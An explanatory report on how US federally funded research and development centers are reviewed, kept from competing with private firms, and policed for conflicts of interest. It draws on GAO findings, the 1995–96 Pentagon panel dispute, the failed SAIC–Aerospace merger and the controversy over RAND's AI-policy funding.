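The written justifications for skipping competition show similar reasoning. Six of the ten that GAO read acknowledged that other sources could meet some of the requirements. Two sponsors had no plans to open the work to competition because they considered their centers unique. Another justification cited expertise that the incumbent had built up over nearly 70 years with the department. That may well be true, but the argument gets stronger with every renewal, regardless of how well the center performs.

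GAO set out only to describe these analyses, so its report is good evidence that sponsors followed the procedure but weak evidence that they reached the right answer. Some agencies had not followed the procedure. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors to operate the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, although the FAR required it to. The inspector general concluded that NASA couldn't know whether it was getting the best value without that assessment. The California Institute of Technology still operated the laboratory in 2026.

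Outside pressure seems to improve the reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO reported in 2008 that most agencies required open competition for the contracts to operate their centers, while the Defense Department kept awarding them directly. GAO also found that the department had made its reviews more detailed and comprehensive in response to criticism. The elaborate searches of 2021 fit that pattern, although their conclusions about who should do the work did not change.

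### What sponsors know about performance

The five-year review depends on what the sponsor learns between reviews. Instruction 5000.77 requires a yearly assessment of each defense center's technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness, and GAO found that every sponsor made one. Nearly all the sponsors relied on ratings from the offices that had paid for the work. One sponsor told GAO that a project score of three out of five or lower leads to a discussion with the center about whether it needs to correct something.

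It is much harder to tell whether a center's work made a difference. Sponsors of six centers told GAO that they struggled to measure effectiveness because a project's results can take years to appear or be hard to quantify. Some used customer ratings or the rate of technology transfer as a substitute. Customer ratings are an especially poor guide to objectivity, which the review is supposed to assess, because a customer may dislike a report for being candid.

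The under secretary's office, which approves the reviews, often knew less than the sponsors. It was entitled to yearly figures on each center's staff time and funding, but between reviews it saw the yearly performance assessments only if sponsors chose to share them. Officials said sponsors usually provided technical results but had resisted requests for other information, such as spending by project.

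GAO recommended requiring sponsors to submit performance information every year, and the department agreed. As of June 2025, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and the department had a revised instruction under review that it planned to issue in fiscal 2025. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still citing the December 2019 version of the instruction and suggested that Congress could order the recommended change.

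GAO found related problems at the Department of Homeland Security in October 2024. The department's science directorate coordinates research projects to avoid duplication, but its process could miss some projects that other parts of the department placed with the centers. The office managing the centers also relied on incomplete surveys of users. It analyzed the numerical ratings but did not comprehensively analyze the written comments, where users might have explained what went wrong.

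### How often a review ends a center

The Congressional Research Service discusses oversight of the centers at length but names none that closed because of a comprehensive review. The ten defense centers on the department's list in December 2019 were the same ten that existed in February 2026, although each had been due for at least one review in between.

Some centers have lost their status since reviews became mandatory in 1984, including the Army's institute at the University of Texas in 1993 and the Logistics Management Institute, which had left the Defense Department's list by 2019. But reviews didn't necessarily cause these departures. The largest wave of closures, in the early 1970s, came before reviews were required.

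A wider Pentagon review in 2026 also left the system in place. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day assessment of nearly 90 research organizations, including the department's own laboratories, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* (2026). The team collected more than 200 data submissions, consulted an independent panel and visited 30 percent of the department's federally funded centers. It found that the evidence did not support eliminating or consolidating institutions, and instead recommended changing how the department funds, measures and governs them. The official who led the study also supervises the centers, so this was not a fully independent check either.

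Sponsors may renew so many agreements because the centers are still needed and sponsors correct problems along the way. Or sponsors may never seriously consider closing a center, because they would lose its experienced staff and have to find a replacement. The record of renewals alone can't show which explanation is right, but the weak tests of alternatives make the second hard to dismiss.

### Replacing the operator instead

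A sponsor can keep a center and change who runs it. The Energy Department has the most experience with this, largely because of pressure from Congress. From fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2009, appropriations acts required the department to hold a competition for every contract to run one of its centers, unless the secretary granted a waiver and justified it in detail to the appropriations committees.

In December 2009 the department adopted its own policy, under which it prefers open competition but decides case by case. It generally holds a competition when an operator performs poorly, when the department sees a chance to lower costs or improve the research, when other capable operators exist, or when it wants to change a laboratory's mission.

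Los Alamos shows what can lead the department to change a laboratory's operator. In 2000 two computer hard drives went missing there. In 2004 the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student shut the laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. In 2016 an investigation found that the laboratory had mishandled hazardous waste, and nine workers were injured at an electrical substation. When the department awarded the contract to a new operator, Triad National Security, in 2018, it cited concerns about the previous operator's performance, including health and safety.

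Triad was only partly new, because one of its three partners, the University of California, had also belonged to the previous operating team. The other two are the research nonprofit Battelle and the Texas A&M University System. Press reports at the time questioned how much would improve. But the competition let the department bring in other partners and write a new contract, which simply renewing the old one would not have done.

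Competitions also take time and money. The department estimated in 2009 that one took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. Critics add that the uncertainty disrupts research. Supporters argue that competitions are still worthwhile. A commission advising the department concluded in 2003 that competition "imposes discipline" and can bring out better performance than oversight alone.

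The department's own experience was less encouraging. In its 2009 policy, it acknowledged some efficiencies and better contract terms, but judged that in most cases the new operators had not outperformed the old ones, and that the improvements might have been possible without competition. The department had an interest in that conclusion because it was replacing a congressional mandate with its own discretion. The judgment also predates the Los Alamos award by nine years. Still, the department had the most direct knowledge of the results, and its judgment is evidence against the idea that replacing an operator reliably improves a laboratory.

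It also leaves out the possible benefit that an incumbent works harder because it could lose the contract, even if no rival ever wins. Comparing old operators with new ones would not detect that effect.

The threat would be more serious for some operators than for others. MIT would still be a university if it lost Lincoln Laboratory. The Aerospace Corporation runs only one center, and losing it would take away the work the Air Force had the company created to do. For an organization like that, a competition to replace the operator would be nearly as serious as a decision to close the center.

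## What exactly are the centers forbidden to compete for?

A center may not bid against ordinary companies for a federal contract, except a contract to run an FFRDC. It may still do work that those companies want if an agency gives it the work directly. Since the 1990s, industry has complained mainly about these direct awards.

### The wording of the ban

The FAR requires each sponsor to write the ban into the sponsoring agreement or the agency's general policies, rather than imposing it on centers directly. Under the codified text, *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, a center may not compete with a company "in response to a Federal agency request for proposal", a formal document in which an agency describes what it wants to buy and invites offers. The 2025 rewrite, *FAR Overhaul*, instead bars competing with non-FFRDCs "for Federal contracts".

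The new wording is broader. Agencies also award contracts through sealed bids, price quotations and broad agency announcements, which invite research proposals in a general field rather than for one particular job. Under the old text, a center could argue that none of these was a request for proposals. The rewrite mostly simplified the language, so its drafters may not have meant to close that gap. Public comment on a permanent version closed on October 19. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the government has not given a date for the final rule.

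Both versions let a center answer requests for information, qualifications or capabilities unless its sponsor objects. Agencies use these requests to find out who could do a job before they decide how to buy it, so a center may tell an agency that it could do a job it is not allowed to bid on. Both versions also let the operator's other businesses bid. The ban covers only competition with non-FFRDCs, so one center may compete against another. It does not cover grants, state contracts or work for private customers, although other limits apply to them.

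Neither version mentions subcontracts. If a company won a federal contract and wanted to pay a center for part of the work, the center would not be the bidder. But it would still need its sponsor's permission, because the FAR treats anyone outside the sponsoring agreement who pays for specific work as a non-sponsor.

Three defense laboratories have their own exception, which comes from a 1994 law. The Department of Defense memo that adopted the rewrite lets Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses respond to "solicitations and announcements" for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. Congress would have had little need to pass the law if everyone had agreed that broad agency announcements fell outside the ban.

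The ban comes from regulation, so regulators can change its wording without Congress, as they did in 2025. The FAR's rules for centers cite a statute, 10 U.S.C. 4126, but only for the limit on opening new centers with defense money.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995) reports two reasons that sponsors gave for the ban. They did not want a center's own chances in a competition to influence its advice, or to have it compete unfairly with companies. Both reasons make sense because the centers help evaluate contractors' proposals and advise the boards that choose the winners. A center that bid for one contract might soon be judging its rivals' bids for another.

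### Limits that are easy to confuse with the ban

Four other rules also restrict a center's market. They apply in different situations, and different bodies can relax them.

| Limit | What it covers | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition ban | Bids against ordinary firms for federal contracts | Regulators, or Congress, as it did for three defense laboratories |
| Privileged access | Any competition with private firms that uses data or facilities the center has because of its status | The FAR provides no exception |
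| Production | Manufacturing in quantity, even if no company wants the work | Congress |
| Non-sponsor work | Work that anyone outside the sponsoring agreement pays for | The sponsor, within the FAR's conditions |
| Commercial clients of defense centers | Work for companies | The Defense Department |

The Congressional Research Service partly merges the competition ban with the rule on privileged access. It describes the access rule as covering competition for federal research contracts, but the FAR does not limit the rule to those contracts. A laboratory that used a supplier's confidential designs to sell a product to an airline would break the rule even though the sale involved no federal contract.

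A center may build trial units, but the FAR gives no number at which production becomes "quantity" production. Sponsors told the 1995 task force that the limit on quantity production was meant to keep the prospect of long production runs from influencing a center's advice about research and development.

The codified rule on non-sponsor work lists both nonprofit and profit-making organizations among the customers a sponsor might allow, but the rewrite's list omits profit-making ones. The list only gives examples, so a civilian sponsor can probably still permit work for companies, though without explicit support in the FAR. Departments add their own controls. Under the Energy Department's acquisition rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, a contractor may accept outside work only through mechanisms the department has approved.

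Under the Defense Department's management plan of the mid-1990s, sponsors were to specify which outside customers a center could accept, and the examples included companies and foreign governments. The department's Instruction 5000.77 now rules out commercial work.

### Applying the rules

Suppose the National Weather Service wants Lincoln Laboratory to improve a radar. Lincoln's sponsor must allow the work, and the job must fit Lincoln's mission or special competency. The Weather Service could order the work through the Defense Department under the Economy Act, a law that lets one agency buy from another. With the sponsor's permission, it could also contract with Lincoln directly, but then it would be responsible for following the government's competition rules. The rewrite also requires the Weather Service to give the sponsor documents about competition with domestic private industry.

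The work must also not be "otherwise available from the private sector", in the words of both the rewrite and the Code of Federal Regulations' *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2002). If several companies already offer the same radar improvement, the Weather Service should go to them. If the agency invites bids, Lincoln can take part only if the program falls under the exception for the three laboratories.

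The ban can therefore encourage awards without competition, the practice that companies dislike most. An agency that wants a center's help cannot let the center compete, so it has to award the work directly or do without the center. The 1995 task force made this point about operators, and thought that letting a separate part of the operator's organization bid would reduce the pressure to obtain work without competition.

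The competition ban doesn't apply when a center licenses an invention, such as a new sensor, to a manufacturer, because the center has not bid for anything and the manufacturer does the production. Passing technology to private firms is part of a research laboratory's purpose, and the Defense Department's plan of the 1990s stated that the ban should not keep laboratories out of "dual-use technology transfer", meaning the transfer of technology with both military and civilian uses, where their agreements authorized it. If the Air Force later asked the center whether to buy the sensor, royalties would give the center a stake in the answer. The rules on conflicts of interest, rather than the ban, have to deal with that.

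If a few of the laboratory's engineers leave to start a company, the ban does not apply to it, because the company is not part of the center. It may bid for any federal contract open to other firms. The FAR's rules for centers do not mention former employees, so only secrecy agreements and other laws protect what the founders learned at the laboratory. The risk is greater if the founders keep their old jobs part-time or the center owns shares in the company. When a whole division left RAND in 1957, the Air Force was more cautious and insisted that the new organization be a nonprofit.

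An operator can bid for ordinary work without using its center. MIT runs Lincoln, for example, but its academic departments may still compete for federal research contracts. This freedom helps the Aerospace Corporation much less, because its one center is its main business. The 1995 task force considered letting nonprofit operators set up clearly separate divisions to compete for other work, but worried that this would draw talent and management attention away from the sponsor. It also expected companies to object to a rival with guaranteed government work and the prestige of a special relationship with the Pentagon. It recommended that operators expand into other fields only when the department judged this to be in the national interest, which is stricter than the FAR. MITRE later tried a cleaner separation by splitting off a new company, Mitretek.

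### Work that companies say they could do

GAO rules on protests from companies that think an agency has awarded a contract unlawfully. If a center broke the ban by answering a solicitation, a losing bidder would have clear grounds to protest. Work given directly to a center is harder to challenge because a company may never learn of the decision. The 1995 task force noted that companies had no way to review how officials chose which work to give to a center.

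The professional services industry, which sells analysis and engineering to the government, told the task force that its own growth had removed the original reason for such centers. Its best evidence was the missile defense program, where the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization failed to get a center of its own and instead hired teams of contractors that excluded hardware makers. The industry said this had solved the problem of conflicts of interest. It also argued that centers helped plan programs they would then have a role in, and were moving into work for civilian agencies.

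These companies accepted that a center might be the best place for long-running data collections, such as those on military recruiting, and for jobs that needed proprietary data firms would not show to a for-profit competitor. Their trade associations had not challenged the research laboratories.

Sponsors replied that they already used companies wherever they could. They admitted that they might occasionally send a center a few tasks that companies could have competed for, but they saw little to gain from changing the system and a serious risk of losing continuity. They added that companies that accepted all the limits centers work under could in time become much like centers. According to the task force, the Defense Department got almost 96 percent of its professional services from organizations other than the centers. The centers' share of the market was therefore small, but that doesn't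 establish whether the work they did needed a center.

The task force doubted that the department could open core work, which needs the special relationship, to competition without losing some of that work's value. But it thought companies were quite capable of doing the rest. Some members at first wanted Aerospace and MITRE's defense center to be competing for all their work within two or three years. In the end the task force agreed to keep both as centers, with a standing panel of outsiders to review how the department used them.

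### The panel the Pentagon wanted to ignore

In November 1995 the Defense Department set up a panel whose members turned against much of the existing system within about a year. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, by the panel's chairman, Gordon England (1997), reports that the panel unanimously found much of the centers' work to be of high quality but not special research that required an FFRDC. When the Air Force created Aerospace in 1960, there was no commercial space industry. By 1996 there was a large one, and ordinary businesses used RAND's methods of operations research to plan car rental capacity. The panel also worried that the centers were falling behind companies in software and communications.

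The panel blamed the centers' core statements, which listed subjects that several centers and many companies could claim as their own, such as "technology assessment" and "resource management". It wanted the department to rewrite the statements around specific projects that had no alternative source, and to open all other work to competition. If that left a center with too little work to remain viable, the department should close it. These recommendations mainly concerned the study and systems engineering centers. The panel postponed its final recommendations on the three laboratories.

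The department's senior users of the centers reacted so strongly that the Defense Science Board printed their response in the report. The Air Force's reviewers advised the department to "ignore the recommendations of the task force and disband the group". The Army also rejected the recommendations. Paul Kaminski, the under secretary for acquisition and technology, complained that he had asked for advice on managing the centers but received "radical solutions to problems that don't exist".

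He mainly argued that the panel had misunderstood the purpose of a center by assuming that centers should do only work that nobody else could do. In his view, the department kept them for their long relationships with sponsors, their freedom from conflicts and their ability to do certain work more effectively than others. He compared this to the way successful companies were choosing long-term suppliers over a series of low bidders. He also pointed to the Air Force's review of a proposed merger between Aerospace and SAIC, a for-profit contractor. The Air Force had considered narrowing Aerospace's core work and opening the rest to competition, but concluded that this would damage Aerospace's role as a trusted adviser. Firms that shared proprietary data with Aerospace had also opposed the merger.

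Kaminski had the better reading of the FAR for a sponsor's own work, but the text gives both sides something to quote. It contains three different tests:

- in the definition of a center, other sources cannot meet the need "as effectively";
- when an agency founds a center or changes its basic mission, other sources "cannot effectively meet" the need;
- when a center works for another agency, the work is not otherwise available from private firms.

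A company that could do a job adequately, but less well than a center, would lose the work under the first test and have a much stronger claim to it under the other two. The panel recommended using centers only where no alternative existed, which would have applied something close to the strictest test to all work.

Neither side had strong evidence about performance. The panel relied on "capabilities known to exist in commercial firms", which shows that companies could plausibly attempt the work, but not that they would do it as well or as cheaply. England's cover memo stated that the system did not provide the best service at the most reasonable cost, while the panel's executive summary said only that it "may not". Kaminski relied heavily on the opinions of officials who used the centers and had reason to like the existing arrangement. His point that the centers received less than 3 percent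 of the department's research and development money did not answer the panel's question about how the department spent that portion. The opposition of Aerospace's data suppliers is more persuasive, because those companies had no obvious reason to protect the center's privileges. But it is stronger evidence for keeping Aerospace independent of a competitor than against opening some of its work to bids.

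### The argument since 2012

The Professional Services Council revived the industry's case in 2012. It argued that many engineering firms were now free of conflicts of interest and that their systems engineering skills were at least as good as the centers'. It again made an exception for the laboratories, because of their specialized test facilities. In a later letter to the Department of Homeland Security, it questioned the scope of that department's center. If the council is right about conflicts, the case for giving systems engineering to a center without competition is much weaker than it was in the 1950s. But a firm's promise to avoid conflicts is useful only if other contractors trust it enough to share their data.

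Congress acted on part of the complaint but did not take work away from the centers. Section 895 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 required the Pentagon to review whether technical advisers to its weapons programs, including FFRDCs, gained an unfair competitive advantage. In an accompanying statement, lawmakers asked the department to examine its decisions to give such advisers work directly when it could have held an open competition.

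The Defense Business Board took a position between the two sides in October 2016. It reported that companies had most of the necessary skills but that there were still reasons to use centers. That position suggests judging each job by whether it needs a center's access to confidential data, long experience or freedom from conflicts of interest, much as the 1995 task force proposed with its idea of core work. This approach is sensible, but it leaves most of the judgment to the sponsor, which may prefer an organization it knows and can hire quickly. In 1994 the Pentagon's inspector general found that sponsors' reasons for using a center included the ease and speed of assigning work.

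The confusion over the legal test has also persisted. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service gave the FAR's test, which is whether other contractors could do the work as effectively, and then immediately gave a stricter one, writing that centers are meant to do only work "that cannot be done by other contractors". But in more than half of the contract justifications that GAO read in 2022, the Defense Department's sponsors conceded that other sources could do part of the work.

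## How are conflicts of interest policed when an operator has affiliates and other funders?

The competition ban applies only to the center, so an operator's other divisions can bid for federal contracts, and some also take money from companies or foundations. The conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep those interests from influencing the center's advice. They depend mostly on what the operator discloses and how its sponsor judges those disclosures.

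### Three kinds of conflict

Federal contract law recognizes three kinds of organizational conflict of interest. The clearest definitions are in a rule proposed in January 2025, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). They cover an organization's affiliates as well as the organization itself, and they include conflicts that might exist, so an agency does not have to prove that anyone acted on one.

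Suppose a center is helping the Air Force buy a satellite, and the center's operator also owns a company that makes sensors:

| Kind of conflict | How it could arise | A typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | The Air Force gives the center its cost estimates, and they reach the sensor company before it bids | A firewall that keeps the estimates from the people preparing the bid |
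| Biased ground rules | The center writes requirements that favor its sister company's sensor, deliberately or not | A bar on the sister company's bidding for that satellite |
| Impaired objectivity | The center compares bids, and one of them includes the sister company's sensor | Advice from more than one source |

A center can't bid for the satellite itself, so unequal access and biased ground rules usually become a problem through an affiliate. Impaired objectivity can arise without one. For example, a center might judge a manufacturer too leniently because the manufacturer pays for some of its outside work.

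Under the proposal, a contractor that knows more because of earlier government work has a "natural advantage", which is not a conflict. Contracting officers would need hard facts, not suspicion, to find a conflict. They could then avoid it, limit the contractor's future bids or approve a plan to reduce the risk. If only the contractor's objectivity were in doubt, they could also accept the risk when the expected benefit outweighed it.

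The 2025 proposal to update the conflict-of-interest rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has not taken effect. According to the law firm Steptoe, the existing rules, in subpart 9.5, have barely changed since the 1960s, and much of the guidance comes from bid protest decisions. Regulators proposed an update in 2011 and withdrew it in 2021. The 2025 proposal followed an order from Congress in December 2022. According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the plain-language rewrite of the FAR left out the new conflict rules, and regulators plan to issue a policy later. The four proposed rules described in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) do not cover Part 9, which contains the existing rules.

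### What the rules demand of a center

An ordinary contractor may have a conflict as long as the agency can manage it. The rule for centers is stricter. Under section 35.017 of the FAR, they must be free from organizational conflicts, act with objectivity and independence, and fully disclose their affairs to the sponsor. The section doesn't define how remote an interest must be before it stops counting, so the sponsor has to decide.

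According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), the Defense Department's Instruction 5000.77 also requires operators to screen employees for conflicts, make them disclose financial and other interests, protect proprietary information, and report any conflict to the contracting officer and the primary sponsor as soon as they identify it. The rules extend to executives, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees who could influence a center's findings. The threshold for disclosing a financial interest in a company is $15,000.

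The separate restriction on trustees who also sit on defense contractors' boards dates from a 1991 law. The department left individual sponsors to approve the conflict-of-interest policies the law required, and declined to set common criteria. A House committee questioned that choice the following year.

Civilian departments have not always gone this far. In 2008 GAO recommended that the Departments of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security revise their policies on personal conflicts of interest to specifically address center employees who could influence research findings or agency decisions. GAO noted that the Defense and Energy departments already had policies for their centers.

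### How the problem changes with the operator

By 1996, all but one of the eight organizations that operated defense centers, the Institute for Defense Analyses, also did other work. According to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), work outside the centers made up about 3 percent of all work at the CNA Corporation, 11 percent at MITRE before it split that year, and 32 percent at RAND. Sponsors could see what a center did for outside customers because they administered the contracts for that work, but they did not have this view of an operator's other divisions.

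Separation is simplest at the Aerospace Corporation, which does little besides run its center. When Aerospace proposed an affiliate for other work in 1995, the Air Force was very reluctant to agree, citing the appearance of a conflict. Aerospace still did some outside business. Washington Technology (1997) reported that by early 1997 it earned about $20 million a year from nondefense work, and that the Air Force had conditionally allowed it to assign 50 people to commercial projects. The main risks at an operator like this are its trustees' other interests and any attempt to merge or expand.

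MIT has far more outside interests than Aerospace does, so it has to separate Lincoln Laboratory from them internally. According to GAO's *Defense Research and Development* (1995), Lincoln is a distinct unit with its own board, but MIT's provost appoints its members and the board only advises the university. The people who oversee the rest of MIT therefore have the final say over Lincoln too. Instruction 5000.77 also doesn't require universities to disclose their outside activities, so the sponsor may know less about MIT's other interests than about those of a stand-alone nonprofit. But a university has no shareholders and rarely sells weapons or satellites.

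MITRE's clients are mostly federal agencies, each with a sponsoring agreement that defines its own center's mission. Their interests can clash even though they don't compete for contracts. If the Federal Aviation Administration and the Air Force wanted the same radio frequencies, for example, MITRE could be advising both. A firewall would protect each agency's information but would not remove MITRE's interest in keeping both as clients. When the Defense Department rejected a MITRE affiliate for commercial work, MITRE's trustees moved that work to a separate corporation.

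The Bell Report of 1962 argued that study centers could serve several clients well, but that systems engineering organizations were mainly valuable when they served only one. The Defense Department encouraged its centers to diversify in the early 1970s, but a 1976 department report recommended that the systems engineering centers stick to defense work.

Corporate ownership raises the most obvious conflicts. Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories through a subsidiary, and Leidos runs the cancer research laboratory at Frederick the same way. A subsidiary can have its own staff, accounts and managers, which helps it meet the FAR's requirement that a center be a separate unit. But the parent still owns the subsidiary and may gain from its advice. Making Space Technology Laboratories a subsidiary did not reassure its parent's rivals.

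The risk depends on whether the center's work affects the parent's business. A laboratory doing basic cancer research may rarely evaluate anything its parent sells. If Sandia had to choose between a Honeywell component and a competitor's, corporate separation from Honeywell would not be enough, and the sponsor would need someone else to make or check the decision.

### What auditors found

In 1995 GAO counted the outside ties of the 141 people who served as trustees of defense centers in fiscal 1993. They had affiliations with 447 private firms, 126 universities, and 91 federal government or military organizations. Of these ties, 51 with firms and 77 with universities were with the Defense Department's 100 largest contractors. One person was a trustee of two centers and had ties to four companies, including one of the country's main weapons producers.

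The trustees also had close ties to each other and to the Pentagon. Sixteen sat on the board of more than one defense center, and 21 were retired admirals or generals. Eight trustees and officers left during the year for executive posts in the government. Thirteen trustees sat on the Defense Science Board, making up 21 percent of its members. Their presence may have influenced that board's generally favorable 1995 report on the centers, although the count doesn't show whether any of them served on the task force that wrote it.

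A center needs trustees who understand weapons, research and government, and most such people have worked for organizations that do business with the Pentagon, so these ties aren't evidence of bad advice. Disclosure still matters because there are so many of them. The department's inspector general reported in 1994 that all the trustees had disclosed their affiliations as their centers' policies required. But the contracting officers at nine of ten centers were personally unaware of those affiliations, so they were not using the information.

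GAO's broader study of August 1996 found that the department had issued little specific guidance on protecting objectivity, and that some sponsors were much stricter than others. The agreement with MITRE contained a general promise to avoid actions that would put its staff in a conflict. CNA's charter and bylaws required every employee to file a yearly conflict-of-interest statement, and its trustees and senior managers also had to report their outside affiliations and financial interests. Employees who failed to report a conflict could lose their jobs.

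The department thought the risk of bias was low because its centers had nonprofit or university operators, could not go into long-term hardware production and could not compete with companies for government service contracts. Those limits weaken a center's own profit motive, but they do much less to prevent conflicts from a trustee's shares or an affiliate's customers, which were GAO's concern. Still, GAO was criticizing the controls, not finding that a center had slanted its advice.

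Congress returned to the subject in section 895 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. Wifcon's *Mitigating potential unfair competitive advantage of technical advisors to acquisition programs*, which gives the section's text and legislative history, shows that a Senate committee considered conflicts at the centers and other nonprofit advisers a "neglected aspect" of earlier reforms. Lawmakers counted unequal access to the officials who award contracts, as well as to information, as an unfair advantage. Including access to officials is useful because a firewall for documents doesn't limit a center's daily contact with its sponsor. Lawmakers also expected the department to set up a way to collect and evaluate complaints.

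Section 895 required only a review within 180 days and new guidance "as necessary", so the Defense Department could comply without changing its policy. In January 2018 the department issued Instruction 5000.77, which contains detailed conflict rules. It's hard to credit section 895 for them, because the department's 2011 management plan already required operators to have policies on organizational and personal conflicts.

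GAO looked again in 2019, this time only at the five study centers, and reported that all five had policies and practices that "incorporate various key elements" of the instruction. The Congressional Research Service describes the policies as in line with the FAR and the department's guidance, which is a little stronger than what GAO wrote. Three of the five centers belong to RAND and share one corporate policy, so GAO was examining three policies. Only the Institute for Defense Analyses' policy explicitly required annual conflict-of-interest training, though representatives of the other centers told GAO that their yearly ethics training covered the subject.

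Some of the practices were strict. CNA locked employees out of its time card system, which stopped their pay, until they finished the training. RAND screened staff for each project instead of once a year, because staff did not know in advance what they would be working on. Center representatives also told GAO about conflicts they had resolved. One RAND employee sold stock inherited during a project, and another stepped aside from a project related to a spouse's commercial work. CNA moved an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy to a different project.

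All of these examples concern individuals. None involves an affiliate's business or a large funder, where moving one employee would not solve the problem. GAO also relied on written policies and interviews, so it could confirm that a center has a procedure and that its managers can describe it, but not whether employees left something out of their disclosures, whether a center ever turned down work because of a conflict, or whether a report would have reached a different conclusion without one. To find out, auditors would have to sample finished projects, identify who stood to gain from the findings, and compare those names with the interests of the staff, the trustees and the operator.

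### The SAIC merger

In August 1996 the Aerospace Corporation announced plans to merge with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a for-profit contractor with 22,000 employees. SAIC would invest more than $200 million in Aerospace, partly for research and partly to give its employees stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Corp. Plans For-Profit Conversion*. Aerospace's president, Pete Aldridge, a former secretary of the Air Force, said falling government support for the centers had hurt morale. The merger would also let Aerospace compete in the growing commercial space industry.

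The head of NASA welcomed the deal between SAIC and Aerospace, arguing that the space industry needed "much more objective systems engineering support" than Cold War arrangements had provided. Washington Technology's *SAIC, Aerospace Match Faces Pentagon Review* (1996) reported that the Professional Services Council called the deal a "home run", in part because it could set a precedent for more buyouts. The Air Force, which provided most of Aerospace's business, worried that the deal would create conflicts of interest, raise its costs and deprive it of its main source of space engineering expertise. The Defense Department as a whole accounted for 93 percent of Aerospace's business.

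Washington Technology's *SAIC's Great Hunger* (1996) cites an unnamed industry official as saying that defense officials removed Aerospace from deliberations over a multibillion-dollar contract for missile-tracking satellites because SAIC, its planned merger partner, had teamed up with one of the bidders. If the account is right, the Air Force lost its adviser on a major purchase because of a merger that had not happened yet. General Robert Dickman, who coordinated the Pentagon's space programs, wrote to Aerospace that he had trouble seeing how a for-profit organization could be independent and impartial.

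To address the conflict of interest, SAIC proposed moving about 400 Aerospace experts to a separate, firewalled unit that would advise program managers, and said it would not bid for any program those experts supported. After about five years, other companies could compete for the unit's work. SAIC also promised the Air Force $167 million in savings over the first five years and $25 million in free research.

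In November 1996 the Air Force rejected the merger, effectively ending it. Its acquisition chief, Arthur Money, wrote that the merger would harm "the trusted agent role the Aerospace FFRDC has served for over 36 years", Aerospace Daily reported. SAIC vice president Duane Andrews maintained that his company and the Air Force had already worked out a solution to the conflict, but the Air Force denied this in February 1997.

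Aldridge, who had supported the merger, came to agree with the Air Force. He said companies such as TRW and Hughes had come "out of the woodwork" to point out that they had shared proprietary information with Aerospace for many years. The merger would have made Aerospace their competitor in commercial space, and he now saw no way to solve that problem.

SAIC's plan seriously tried to address all three kinds of conflict on future Air Force programs. It did less to protect the information Aerospace already had. TRW and Hughes had given their designs to a nonprofit that did not compete with them, and even with a firewall, they would have had to trust a different kind of owner with those designs. SAIC's promise not to bid also covered only programs that the separate unit supported, so SAIC could still compete in the commercial market.

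SAIC's one good counterargument appeared in a draft by the Pentagon's advisory panel. The panel pointed out that firms such as McKinsey and Perot Systems kept long relationships with major clients and had access to their sensitive data while making a profit elsewhere. Aldridge called the comparison naive because Aerospace's relationship with potential rivals went much deeper. He had a point, because a satellite maker that wants Air Force business may have little choice about sharing its secrets with Aerospace, whereas a consulting firm's client chooses to share its own.

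Antitrust regulators had objected to a similar combination earlier that year. Litton, one of the two builders of the Navy's Aegis destroyers, was buying PRC, which gave the Navy engineering help on the same program. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), the Federal Trade Commission argued that the deal would give Litton access to sensitive information about its rival, General Dynamics, and Litton settled the charges. PRC was not an FFRDC, so concern about an adviser's owner was not limited to the centers. But the Air Force, as Aerospace's sponsor and main customer, could stop the SAIC merger without showing that the deal would violate antitrust law.

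SAIC, which was unacceptable as an owner of Aerospace, renamed itself Leidos in 2013, and a Leidos subsidiary runs the Frederick laboratory. The company could be acceptable there because a cancer laboratory does not hold rival satellite makers' designs or help choose between their bids.

The suppliers' objections mattered partly because a center usually needs their permission to use their data. In December 2017 the Defense Department began a three-year pilot program so that centers would not have to ask hundreds of contractors for access. By September 2019 six centers had enrolled 33 projects, according to GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020), which called for better oversight and evaluation of the program. Easier access may well improve the research, but it also gives suppliers fewer chances to object when they no longer trust a center's owner.

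### Philanthropic money at RAND

The conflict-of-interest dispute at RAND was about grants for research on AI policy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). In September 2023 Matheny joined the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic, an AI developer in which Moskovitz had invested. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from that investment into his philanthropy.

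Around the same time, people at RAND were promoting AI regulation. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior researcher there, circulated a proposal to license advanced AI systems, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. He told recipients that it was not a RAND report. Critics argued that licensing would protect leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose extra costs on those same companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which makes the claim that RAND was simply promoting the company's wishes less convincing.

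RAND then helped with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had provided substantial written drafts. In a September 2024 letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, argued that RAND had played an "outsized role" and that its funding and personal ties linked it to companies that benefited from the order. He asked what part RAND had played in the drafting and which of its staff had received pay from other organizations. His question about staff pay was fair, though the letter is openly partisan and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies.

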